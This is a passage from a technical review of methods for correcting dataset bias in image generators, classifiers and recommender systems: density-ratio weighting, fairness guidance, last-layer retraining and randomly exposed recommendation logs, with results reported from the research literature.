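| 25% | 0.090 / 19.2 | 0.087 / 14.2 | 0.010 / 9.0 |
| 10% | 0.107 / 20.4 | 0.105 / 20.0 | 0.062 / 10.7 |
| 5% | 0.167 / 23.0 | 0.107 / 23.0 | 0.035 / 20.1 |
| 2.5% | 0.246 / 25.8 | 0.130 / 23.6 | 0.092 / 20.7 |

A discrepancy of 0.246 means that about 67% of the images show one gender, and 0.092 means about 57%. So weighting left much of the bias in place with a reference set of 2.5%. Fine-tuning made better use of the same clean images, but its image quality also suffered when there were few of them.

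Fine-tuning also doesn't require access to the biased data. Teo and colleagues fine-tuned a StyleGAN2 model that others had trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. With a balanced set 2.5% as large as the original data, fairTL++ reduced the discrepancy from 0.376 to 0.025 for moustaches and from 0.102 to 0.067 for gender.

### What if the two sets come from different cameras?

The weight formula requires shared support, meaning that any image that could occur in the reference distribution must also be possible in the biased one. If the biased set contains no men, there are no images of men to give more weight. The theoretical minimum loss also assumes that each group looks the same in both sets, for example that men in the biased set resemble men in the reference set.

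Both assumptions hold in the CelebA experiments because both sets came from CelebA, so there was no risk that the classifier would separate them by camera, lighting or file format. In the realistic case Choi and colleagues describe, an organisation such as the World Bank carefully collects the reference set, while the biased set comes from the internet. The classifier could then separate the sets by such differences much more easily than by gender.

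Suppose every reference image comes from one type of camera, a fifth of the biased images come from that type, and camera type is unrelated to gender. The correct density ratio is zero for the biased images from other cameras. The remaining women get a weight of 2.8 and the remaining men a weight of 25. The gender balance is still right, but the effective sample size drops from 36% to 7.2%, or 720 images out of 10,000. If none of the biased images resemble the reference images, their weights are all close to zero, and the generator must again learn from the reference set alone.

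The formula is working as intended. It is designed to reproduce the reference distribution, including the cameras, and nothing in it specifies that the user cares only about gender.

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), a neural network identified which of three large web collections an image came from with 84.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. In *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), Saleknia and Sabokrou traced much of this ability to the images' original resolution, which leaves faint marks when software resizes them. They isolated those marks by shrinking each image, enlarging it again and subtracting the original. Networks trained only on the difference scored 88–89%, higher than networks trained on the photographs themselves. When given 1,000 meaningless textures at a resolution typical of one collection, the networks assigned 75–83% of them to that collection.

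These experiments didn't involve generators, but the density-ratio classifier has the same task of telling which collection an image came from. Checking its calibration would not reveal the problem, because a classifier that tells the collections apart by camera can still be perfectly calibrated. If the group shares in both collections are known, it is more useful to compare the classifier's loss on held-out images with the theoretical minimum for a classifier that uses only group membership. If the loss is well below that minimum, the classifier must be using something else.

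One possible remedy is to compare the images by features that depend less on file format. Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped features from DINOv2, a general image model, into three clusters without using the collection labels. Because the clusters matched the collections for only 47% of the images, Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ little in content. But a simple classifier trained on the same features still reached 67% accuracy, so such features would reduce the risk without removing it.

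### Estimating the ratio at every noise level

Even when both sets come from the same source, the classifier can be far too confident. In *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2024) examined the weights for a version of FFHQ with 80% women and a reference set one-eighth as large. The ideal weights would be 0.625 for women and 2.5 for men, but more than 75% of the biased images received a weight below 0.01, so most of the data had practically no influence on training. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating a density ratio when two distributions are far apart and samples are few.

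Diffusion models add random noise to images in small steps and learn to reverse the process. At each noise level t, the model learns the score, ∇ log p_t(x_t), which is the direction in which a noisy image x_t should change to become more probable. The noise hides the details that distinguish the two sets, which brings their distributions closer together and makes the ratio easier to estimate. Kim and colleagues therefore train one classifier on images at all noise levels, which gives a separate ratio w_t for each level.

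The ratio then has two uses. It weights the loss as before, and it corrects the score. Since w_t is the reference density divided by the biased density at that level,

∇ log p_ref,t(x_t) = ∇ log p_bias,t(x_t) + ∇ log w_t(x_t).

Ordinary training on the biased images teaches the model the first term on the right, and the classifier supplies the second. For an original image x₀ and its noisy version x_t, the loss of the model s_θ is

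w_t(x_t) × ‖s_θ(x_t, t) − ∇ log p(x_t | x₀) − ∇ log w_t(x_t)‖²,

averaged over images and noise levels, with an additional factor that depends only on t. Kim and colleagues prove that if the ratios are exact, the best model under this loss has the score of the reference distribution.

Four ways of training were compared by FID against the full unbiased dataset. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, some of which are much rarer than others in the biased version. The FFHQ results are for a biased set that is 90% women.

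| Training | CIFAR-10, 5% reference | CIFAR-10, 50% reference | FFHQ, 1.25% reference | FFHQ, 12.5% reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set only | 16.47 | 5.19 | 12.69 | 6.22 |
| Both sets, unweighted | 12.99 | 7.35 | 8.59 | 5.75 |
| One weight per image | 15.79 | 4.28 | 11.68 | 5.60 |
| Ratio at each noise level | 11.51 | 4.06 | 8.06 | 4.83 |

With the smallest reference sets, a single weight per image gave a worse FID than no correction. But the uncorrected model was still biased, with two of the ten classes making up 40% of its output on CIFAR-10 with a 5% reference set.

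The weights contributed little to the new method's success. On CIFAR-10 with a 5% reference set, weighting alone gave an FID of 13.27, slightly worse than using neither weighting nor the score correction. The score correction alone gave 11.62, almost as good as using both.

On CelebA, with a balanced reference set of 5%, the method reduced the share of women without black hair from 46.5% in the data to 31.0% in the generated images, against a target of 25%. A model trained only on the reference set came closer, at 28.0%, but had a worse FID (2.82 against 2.40). So a diffusion model, unlike the GAN of 2020, could learn recognisable faces from the reference set alone, and adding the skewed images mainly improved the quality of the faces.

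Later work develops the same idea but still needs extra information. *Sobolev Regularized Score Difference Estimation in Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses how to learn the noise-dependent ratio, which still requires samples from both distributions. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) combines density-ratio weights with predictions from a model already trained on the biased data. It takes the ratio estimator as an input, and its experiments use small synthetic datasets. *Ambient Dataloops* (2026) requires a noise threshold to be set for each image and uses the image only at noise levels above it, so that flawed images help where noise hides their flaws.

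### Combining several biased sources

A user who has several biased sources and knows how each one selected its data doesn't need a clean reference set. Clémençon, Laforgue and Vogel studied this approach for image classifiers in *Fighting Selection Bias in Statistical Learning* (2022). The weights it produces could multiply a generator's loss in the same way.

For example, suppose that 30% of a population is under 30, 50% is between 30 and 60, and 20% is over 60. Source A photographs only people under 60, and source B only people over 30. A has 0.6 young people for each middle-aged one, and B has 0.4 old people for each middle-aged one. Because the middle-aged group appears in both, we can join the ratios into 0.6 : 1 : 0.4, or 30 : 50 : 20, which is the population's true mix even though neither source is representative.

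In general, each source k has a selection rule ω_k(z), which gives the relative chance that it includes an example z. If λ_k is source k's share of the combined data, the correct weight for z is proportional to

1 / Σₖ [λ_k ω_k(z) / Ω_k].

Ω_k is the average of ω_k over the target population. The user doesn't need to know it, because the method estimates it from the overlap between sources. There are three conditions:

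- **Known rules.** The user must know the selection rules at least approximately. Clémençon and colleagues prove that errors shrinking in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, are small enough.
- **Coverage.** Every part of the target population must appear in at least one source.
- **Overlap.** A chain of overlapping sources must connect them all. If A had only young people and B only old people, nothing in the data would show how many of each there should be.

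Whole photographs almost never overlap, since no two are the same. Clémençon and colleagues therefore define the rules on a few summary features. In one experiment, they divided CIFAR-10 into eight sources by the average colour of each picture's border, to mimic different backgrounds. Accuracy after correction was 54.9% when the sources overlapped little and 80.4% when they overlapped more. When the sources also differed in size, the figures were 32.5% and 61.9%.

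Another experiment is weaker evidence for the method than its scores suggest. Five sources contained different classes of picture, and the corrected classifier scored 90.0–91.0%, compared with 92.9% for training on the original CIFAR-10. The five sources were already balanced when combined, so the correct weights were equal, and the experiment measures how much the correction lowers accuracy when none is needed. The researchers also gave the method the test set's class proportions, which were balanced.

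So selection rules can replace clean data, but they require knowing whom the dataset excludes. A survey team may well know this, but someone who has scraped a million faces from the internet usually doesn't.

### What do current methods still require?

Much recent work leaves the training data unchanged and steers a trained generator while it produces images. The user then needs a way to specify which attribute to control and in what proportions. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) lists what thirteen earlier methods for diffusion models require. Eight need reference images, labelled images or a classifier trained for the attribute, at least in their most effective version. Four work from a text description. The last looks for clusters automatically, so with that one the user can't choose the attribute.

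*Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026), one of the eight, lets the user state the target directly, such as half men and half women, instead of demonstrating it with a reference set. The user can also ask for two attributes to be independent, so the method addresses spurious correlations as well as under-representation. But it relies on a classifier to recognise the attributes, and training one ordinarily requires labelled images.

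The new method of d'Audiffret and colleagues replaces both the reference set and the labels with sentences:

1. The user describes each value of the attribute, for example "a person with eyeglasses" and "a person without eyeglasses", and chooses the proportions.
2. SigLIP 2, a model that places images and text in a shared space, turns the sentences into directions in that space.
3. A small adapter predicts where each unfinished image will end up in the space. It needs training only once per generator, without attribute labels.
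4. At every step, the method assigns each image in a batch to one of the values so that the batch has the chosen proportions. Images go to the values they already resemble most, as far as the proportions allow, and the method pushes each one in the corresponding direction.

For a generator trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, this method reduced the fairness discrepancy from 0.257 to 0.008 for gender and from 0.666 to 0.065 for eyeglasses. Balancing Act, an earlier method that uses labels, reached 0.043 and 0.187. The results were weaker on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, where the discrepancy for gender fell from 0.564 to 0.200. DiffLens, which uses labelled images, did better on gender (0.046) but much worse on race (0.401, against 0.195 for the new method).

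A text description can now do much of what a reference set did in 2020. The information comes from SigLIP 2, which learned what the words mean from other data and may have its own biases. Guidance also can't produce what the generator hardly ever makes, and male nurses remained difficult for Stable Diffusion. Steering one attribute can shift another. For example, controlling eyeglasses changed the gender balance. The user also has to name each attribute, so a sentence about gender does nothing to correct an imbalance in age. A reference set can correct an imbalance that nobody has thought of, if the set itself doesn't have it.

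Correcting the training data may not be enough for text-to-image models. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) separates the bias in the model from the bias added by prompt guidance, which users can strengthen to make images follow the prompt more closely. Guidance is meant to produce images from a distribution proportional to p(x) × p(y | x)^w, where x is the image, y is the prompt and w is the guidance strength. Suppose a model produces equal numbers of men and women without a prompt, but gives pictures of men a 60% chance of matching "doctor" and pictures of women a 40% chance. Then 60% of the doctors will be men at w = 1, and 88% will be men at w = 5.

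Clean data also remains useful for evaluation. d'Audiffret and colleagues used no reference images to steer the generator, but they measured image quality by FID against a debiased reference set and group shares with classifiers. *Fair GANs through model rebalancing for extremely imbalanced class distributions* (2023) measures fairness without a reference set, by declaring that all groups should be equally common. It also argues that FID is a poor guide to quality when no balanced set is available, because even real photographs score badly against a set that shows different ethnic groups. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) relied instead on two human evaluators, who agreed that its corrected images were more diverse in gender, age and ethnicity.

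## How much does a balanced held-out set help a classifier?

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), a method from Kirichenko and colleagues, can correct a biased classifier with a few hundred balanced examples because it changes only the network's last layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each label. If the network has learned separate features for the bird and the background, the bias may lie mainly in the last layer's weights.

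The method has four steps:

1. Train the whole network on the skewed training set in the standard way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and use the frozen layers to compute the features z of each held-out example.
3. Keep all the held-out examples from the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from every other group.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to this balanced set.

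With two labels, coded as y = +1 and y = −1, the last step is a logistic regression. It looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−y(w · z + b))) + λ‖w‖₁,

where the sum runs over the balanced examples. The first term measures how badly the new layer predicts the labels. The second is a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. In the balanced set, half the birds of each kind are on water, so features of the background no longer help to predict the label.

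Kirichenko and colleagues took their held-out examples from the benchmarks' validation sets. The smallest validation group has 133 images in Waterbirds and 182 in CelebA, so the balanced sets contain 532 and 728 images. The network produces 2,048 features, which makes it easy to overfit so few examples. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 87.7% to 92.9%. The researchers also repeated steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random subsets and averaged the weights.

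### Had the network learned the core feature?

DFR can work only if the frozen layers already represent the core feature. To check whether they do, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of birds on their expected background. They tested each network on ordinary images and on images of the same birds on a plain grey background.

| Training birds on expected background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
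|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last network's training data had no birds on unexpected backgrounds. On ordinary images it did worse than guessing in its worst group, but with the backgrounds removed it recognised birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. So it could tell the birds apart, but its predictions on ordinary images depended more on the background.

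The network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This may explain why changing the weights is enough. If the last layer simply adds the two kinds of evidence, new weights can remove the background's contribution and keep the bird's.

But these networks had first trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned about birds there. A new last layer on top of a network trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7% on Waterbirds, while DFR with a network trained from scratch on Waterbirds reached 53.9%. On CelebA the order was reversed, with 73.1% for the ImageNet features and 85.0% for a network trained from scratch. The Waterbirds result therefore depends heavily on pretraining, and CelebA is better evidence that a network can learn the core feature from skewed data.

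### What does the correction gain and cost?

The table compares standard training, DFR and group DRO in the 2022 experiments. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then mean accuracy.

| Benchmark | Standard training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 92.9% / 94.2% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 74.7% / 82.1% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
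| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 9 to 41 points and lowered mean accuracy by 1 to 5 points. Mean accuracy fell partly because it weights each group by its share of the training data. On Waterbirds, 95% of the weight goes to birds on their expected background, where the background is useful evidence. A model that ignores the background makes more mistakes on these images.

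A replication, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023), reports how DFR changed accuracy in each group. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 92.6% for waterbirds on land and from 86.5% to 91.3% for landbirds on water, but fell from 99.6% to 95.6% for landbirds on land and from 96.5% to 95.1% for waterbirds on water. Whether DFR raises or lowers the mean depends on the target distribution. The mean falls from 98.1% to 95.3% with the groups weighted as in the training data, but rises from 91.2% to 93.5% on the test set, where half of each kind of bird is on each background.

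The mean also falls because balancing the groups changes how common each label is. About 15% of the people in CelebA are blond, but half of those in a group-balanced set are. The new last layer therefore learns too high a base rate for blond hair and wrongly labels more people as blond. The mean may have fallen so little on MultiNLI because its three labels are equally common to begin with, although the shortcut there is also weaker.

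### How does group DRO work?

DFR needs group labels only for the validation set. Group DRO achieves similar results but also needs them for the whole training set.

Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g. Changing the parameters to suit only the current worst group would make training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight q_g and adjust the weights gradually. The weights start equal, and training alternates between two updates:

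1. Take an example from group g with loss ℓ, multiply q_g by exp(ηℓ), and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Change the network's parameters to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to q_g.

Suppose two groups have losses of 2 and 0.1, and the step size η is 0.1. After one update for each group, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. After ten updates each, the weights are 0.87 and 0.13 if the losses haven't changed. The first group then has much more influence on the network until its loss falls.

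Group DRO fails if the network can memorise the training data, because the training loss is then close to zero in every group and there is no worst group to improve. In the 2019 experiments, group DRO with ordinary settings had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in CelebA, the same as standard training. A much stronger penalty on the network's parameters prevented memorisation and raised group DRO's score to 86.7%. With the same penalty, standard training scored 37.8%, because it improved accuracy on the other groups at the expense of blond men. On MultiNLI the stronger penalty didn't help, but stopping training early raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

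Small groups remain easier to overfit. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the size of the group and C is a tunable constant. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, and it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

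A simpler use of the same labels is to sample every group equally often. With both methods tuned, equal sampling reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, slightly below standard training. Equal sampling doesn't produce equal losses when some groups are harder to learn, and group DRO adapts to that difference.

### How little clean data is enough?

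In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) reduced the number of worst-group examples in the balanced set while keeping its total size fixed. Their balanced CelebA set had 92 people from each group. When they kept 25% of the worst-group examples, the set had 23 blond men and 161 blond women, and the other two groups stayed the same. Averaged over four benchmarks, the first quarter of the worst-group examples produced 67% of the total improvement over standard training.

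Some of the improvement came from balancing the labels rather than from those few examples, since the reduced set still had equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, unlike the standard training data. That suggested a method that needs no group labels, class-balanced retraining, which refits the last layer on held-out data with equal numbers from each label. It also helps rare groups indirectly. In CelebA, giving the two hair colours equal weight raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%.

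The table gives the worst-group accuracies. CivilComments has four groups here instead of 16, so its scores aren't comparable with those above.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, class-balanced | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer retrained, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Last layer retrained, class-balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
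| Selective finetuning (SELF) | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| DFR | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

On average, class-balanced retraining reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% for retraining without balancing. This average overstates the benefit of class balancing because the held-out images for Waterbirds came from its validation set, whose backgrounds are already balanced. On CelebA, class-balanced retraining was 13 points behind DFR, and on MultiNLI it did worse than class-balanced standard training.

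**Selective last-layer finetuning** (SELF), also from LaBonte and colleagues, tries to find the useful held-out examples before anyone labels them. The best version picks the examples on which the fully trained network's predictions differ most from those of a copy saved earlier in training. Someone then labels those examples, sometimes as few as 20, and the method adjusts the existing last layer on them. The selected sets contained a larger share of worst-group examples. But on CelebA, adjusting the last layer on randomly chosen examples already gave 80.2%, with large differences between runs. Much of SELF's lead over class-balanced retraining there may therefore come from slightly adjusting the old layer instead of fitting a new one.

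**Automatic feature reweighting.** AFR, the method of *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replaces group labels with the network's own mistakes. It trains the network on 80% of the training data and retrains the last layer on the other 20%, which is just as skewed. Each example i in the second part gets the weight

μᵢ = β_{yᵢ} exp(−γ p̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ β_{yⱼ} exp(−γ p̂ⱼ).

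Here p̂ᵢ is the probability that the network gave the correct label, and β_y is 1 divided by the number of examples with label y. A larger γ gives relatively more weight to examples whose correct label got a low probability. If γ = 4, an example whose correct label got a probability of 5% has about 37 times the weight of one with the same label that got 95%. If γ = 0, the weights only balance the labels. The method also penalises large changes from the old last layer, to avoid losing accuracy on the common groups.

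A network that relies on the background makes most of its mistakes on birds shown against unexpected backgrounds, so the weights roughly balance the groups. On Waterbirds with γ = 4.4, the four groups received 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight. Worst-group accuracy reached 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on the 16-group version of CivilComments.

AFR clearly outperformed DFR when group labels were very scarce. With only five group-labelled Waterbirds images, AFR, which used the labels only to choose its settings, achieved nearly its full improvement. DFR used them to fit the last layer, overfitted and did worse than standard training. With more labels, DFR overtook AFR on CelebA.

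CelebA is difficult for AFR because the network also makes many mistakes on blond women, who outnumber blond men by 16 to 1. Weights based on mistakes therefore go mostly to the women. The researchers trained a second network to find the weights that best balance the groups, using only the first network's predictions and the correct labels, but it couldn't balance them either. Retraining on the same data with weights based on the true groups reached 86%, so what AFR lacked was group information.

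The same experiments included a harder task, detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from two sources, where the source was the spurious feature. With standard training, the classifier was right on only 4.4% of the worst group. AFR raised this to 56.0%, and DFR, which uses balanced data, raised it to 59.8%, still not much better than random guessing. Mean accuracy fell from 95.3% to 70.1% with AFR and 64.2% with DFR.

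### Why does retraining the last layer help?

LaBonte and colleagues also reported a "free lunch". They held out 5% of the training data, trained the network on the rest, and retrained the last layer on equal numbers of held-out examples from each label. On three of the four benchmarks, this beat class-balanced training on all the data, by up to 17 points. The held-out data had the same skewed groups as the rest, so it was unclear where the improvement came from. If retraining removed bias by itself, clean data would matter less than it seems.

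LaBonte and Muthukumar returned to this puzzle with two other researchers in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., December 2025). They first tested an explanation based on neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples with the same label become nearly identical. Under this hypothesis, the features converge on an average dominated by the largest group, which biases the last layer. The features of held-out examples stay varied because the network hasn't trained on them. Retraining would then gradually find the boundary with the largest margin, the one farthest from the nearest examples, which in some settings is also best for the worst group.

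The evidence went against each part of this explanation. The features had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The retrained layer was still far from the largest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin was also a poor predictor of accuracy in that group, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

The researchers then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples, from 1:20 to 1:1, separately in the training data and the held-out set. They kept the amount of data fixed, balanced the labels, and included the held-out examples in standard training too. Retraining clearly beat standard training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training data, and it did worse when the held-out set was less balanced.

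Across these ratios, the worst-group accuracies of retraining and standard training were closely correlated on Waterbirds and CivilComments (above 0.9 on average). The correlations were weaker on MultiNLI (0.74 to 0.87) and uneven on CelebA (0.35 to 0.93), so the explanation is less certain for those two datasets. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1:1. Equal group sizes are therefore a good default but not always the best choice.

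When Hill and colleagues used the benchmarks' ordinary group ratios and didn't balance the labels, retraining gave no clear improvement on any of the four datasets. The earlier "free lunch" comparison had balanced the labels by showing the network examples of the rarer label more often. Doing this while training the whole network can badly damage worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments, so the baseline was weak. Retraining only the last layer avoids the damage. AFR fits the same explanation, since its weights effectively make the held-out set more balanced.

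Most of the benefit comes from the balance of the held-out set, but rare examples can also be more useful if the network has not already trained on them. Kirichenko and colleagues tried DFR with a balanced subset of CelebA's training photographs. This subset was over seven times as large as the balanced validation set, but worst-group accuracy was only 80.7%, compared with 88.3% using the validation set. The network had memorised the blond men in the training data, so its features for them no longer resembled its features for new blond men. When the researchers kept blond men out of the first stage of training and used them only to retrain the last layer, worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0%.

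### When is the last layer not enough?

No choice of weights can recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested for this failure on the Dominoes datasets. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious feature. The bottom half shows a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the dataset, and determines the label. They trained the networks from scratch, without ImageNet pretraining.

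When the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, retraining the last layer on balanced data recovered the core feature almost perfectly. When the top half always matched, the original networks had 0% worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. Retraining the last layer raised this to about 99% for the digits and about 92% for the clothes, but only to about 61% for the cars and trucks.

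For comparison, the researchers trained networks on the top half alone and then retrained the last layer on whole images. These networks scored 92.5% for the digits, 92.1% for the clothes and 61.4% for the cars and trucks. So for the clothes and vehicles, the networks trained on whole images had learned nothing measurable from the bottom half. General-purpose features were good enough to tell a coat from a dress, but not a car from a truck. In these datasets, counterexamples making up only 1% of the main training data were enough for the network to learn the core feature.

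Networks trained on ImageNet often recognise objects by texture. When shape and texture conflicted, a standard network classified images by shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%. Training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%, but that network was less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures (60.3%, against 65.1% for the network with only its last layer retrained).

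Le and colleagues tested DFR on classifying photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. In the training data, 46% of the benign cases have a coloured patch on the skin and none of the malignant ones do. The researchers created the missing group by adding patches to malignant images, and retrained the last layer with 60 images from each group.

| Group | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
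| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Average | 90.1% | 87.4% |

The corrected model missed 14 of every 100 malignant lesions without a patch, down from 36, but it wrongly flagged 22 of every 100 benign lesions without a patch, up from 6. Le and colleagues measure the gain on the group that scored worst before the correction, which gives 21 points. A different group scores worst after the correction, so comparing the lowest score before with the lowest score after gives a gain of 13 points.

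Much of this change may have little to do with the patches. If the original model had treated a patch as strong evidence of a benign lesion, adding one to malignant images should have lowered its accuracy, but its accuracy on them was almost the same with and without a patch. The training data had more than seven benign cases for each malignant one, while the balanced set had equal numbers, so the new last layer would call more lesions malignant in any case. The 98.6% for malignant lesions with a patch is also suspicious because the retraining set contained artificially added patches only on malignant images, so the last layer may have learned to recognise the editing.

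Le and colleagues also examined which parts of the image activated individual features. DFR had set 96% of the weights to zero, and some of the features it discarded responded mainly to patches. Some of the features it kept responded only to the lesion, but others responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. The last layer can only scale such a mixed feature as a whole, so separating the lesion from the patch would require changing the earlier layers. The researchers caution that activation maps may be inaccurate and that results from one skin dataset may not apply elsewhere.

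## What does it take to collect unbiased data?

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) needs only a few hundred balanced examples, but Kirichenko and colleagues took theirs from benchmarks that already recorded each example's group. In most applications, someone has to collect such examples first. Researchers have deliberately done this in two fields, recommender systems and photographs of people.

### Showing people random items

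A recommender system chooses which videos, songs or products to show each user and learns from the responses. Its logs contain no responses to items it didn't show.

Suppose 20 out of 100 users would enjoy a certain video. The system is fairly good at finding them, so it shows the video to 16 of these 20 and to 8 of the other 80. The log then contains 24 viewers, and two-thirds of them enjoyed the video, although only a fifth of all users would. By Bayes' rule,

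P(enjoys | shown) = P(enjoys) × P(shown | enjoys) / P(shown) = 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.24 = 0.67.

The log gives the right answer only if P(shown | enjoys) equals P(shown), meaning that whether a user is shown the video doesn't depend on whether they would enjoy it. A platform can guarantee this by choosing users at random. If it shows the video to ten random users, two of them will enjoy it on average.

Importance weights could also correct the log. Weighting each viewer by 1 divided by their chance of being shown the video gives 16/0.8 = 20 people who enjoy it and 8/0.1 = 80 who don't. But these chances depend on who would enjoy the video, and the log doesn't record that for people who never saw it. With random exposure, the platform sets the chances itself. Random choice also makes exposure independent of every other user trait, including traits nobody has thought of, which balancing a dataset by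 gender can't do.

The table shows three datasets with a random part, using sizes from Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRand*.

| Dataset | Users in random part | Items in random part | Random responses | Ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 5,400 | 1,000 songs | 54,000 | 311,704 |
| Coat | 290 | 300 coats | 4,640 | 6,960 |
| KuaiRand | 27,285 | 7,583 videos | 1,186,059 | 322,278,385 |

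For the two smaller datasets, researchers asked people to rate items picked at random, 10 songs each in one and 16 coats each in the other. KuaiRand comes from normal use of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with over 300 million daily users. From 22 April to 8 May 2022, whenever the system drew up a list of videos for one of the selected users, there was a fixed probability that it would replace one video on the list, chosen at random, with a random video from a pool of 7,583. The company keeps the probability secret, and the users didn't know about the replacements. The app recorded 12 kinds of response, such as likes and viewing time.

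Random exposure removes the system's influence on which of the pool's videos a user saw, but other biases may remain. The pool is tiny compared with the 32 million videos in the ordinary logs. Gao and colleagues started with over 200,000 users and kept only those who had seen at least ten random videos, who are probably heavier users than average. Random exposure also can't correct problems with the responses themselves, for example if viewing time is a poor measure of enjoyment.

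### How AutoDebias learns from the random slice

The random part is usually too small to train a recommender on its own. In *AutoDebias*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2021) use it to learn how to correct the biased ratings instead. Their recommender f minimises

(1/n) Σₖ wₖ δ(f(uₖ, iₖ), rₖ) + Σ_{u,i} v_{ui} δ(f(u, i), m_{ui}),

where f(u, i) is the predicted rating of item i by user u, and δ measures the error. The first sum covers the n ratings in the log, each with a weight wₖ. The second covers all pairs of users and items, and gives each pair an invented rating m_{ui} with weight v_{ui}. It is needed because weights can't correct for items that the system never shows to some users.

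Many earlier methods are special cases of this formula in which researchers choose the weights and invented ratings by other means. AutoDebias learns them by repeating three steps:

1. Make a trial update of the recommender, using the current corrections.
2. Measure the trial recommender's loss on the random ratings, and adjust the corrections in the direction that would have reduced it.
3. Go back to the recommender as it was before the trial, and update it with the new corrections.

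Yahoo! R3 has 15.4 million user-item pairs, far too many to correct separately. The method therefore calculates each weight wₖ as the product of three factors, one each for the user, the item and the rating. It must still learn over 16,000 factors from a few thousand random ratings, so overfitting remains a risk.

Chen and colleagues used 2,700 of the 54,000 random ratings in Yahoo! R3 to learn the corrections, another 2,700 to choose settings and the remaining 48,600 for testing. For Coat, the numbers were 232, 232 and 4,176. In the results below, NDCG@5 measures how well the model's top five items match the user's preferences, and AUC is the chance that the model ranks a liked item above a disliked one. Higher is better for both.

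| Method | Yahoo! R3, NDCG@5 | Yahoo! R3, AUC | Coat, NDCG@5 | Coat, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased ratings | 0.550 | 0.727 | 0.500 | 0.747 |
| Trained on random ratings | 0.449 | 0.573 | 0.358 | 0.580 |
| Trained on both | 0.554 | 0.730 | 0.504 | 0.750 |
| Doubly robust (weights and invented ratings) | 0.552 | 0.723 | 0.521 | 0.765 |
| KD-Label (learns from a model trained on random ratings) | 0.580 | 0.740 | 0.504 | 0.748 |
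| AutoDebias | 0.645 | 0.741 | 0.522 | 0.766 |

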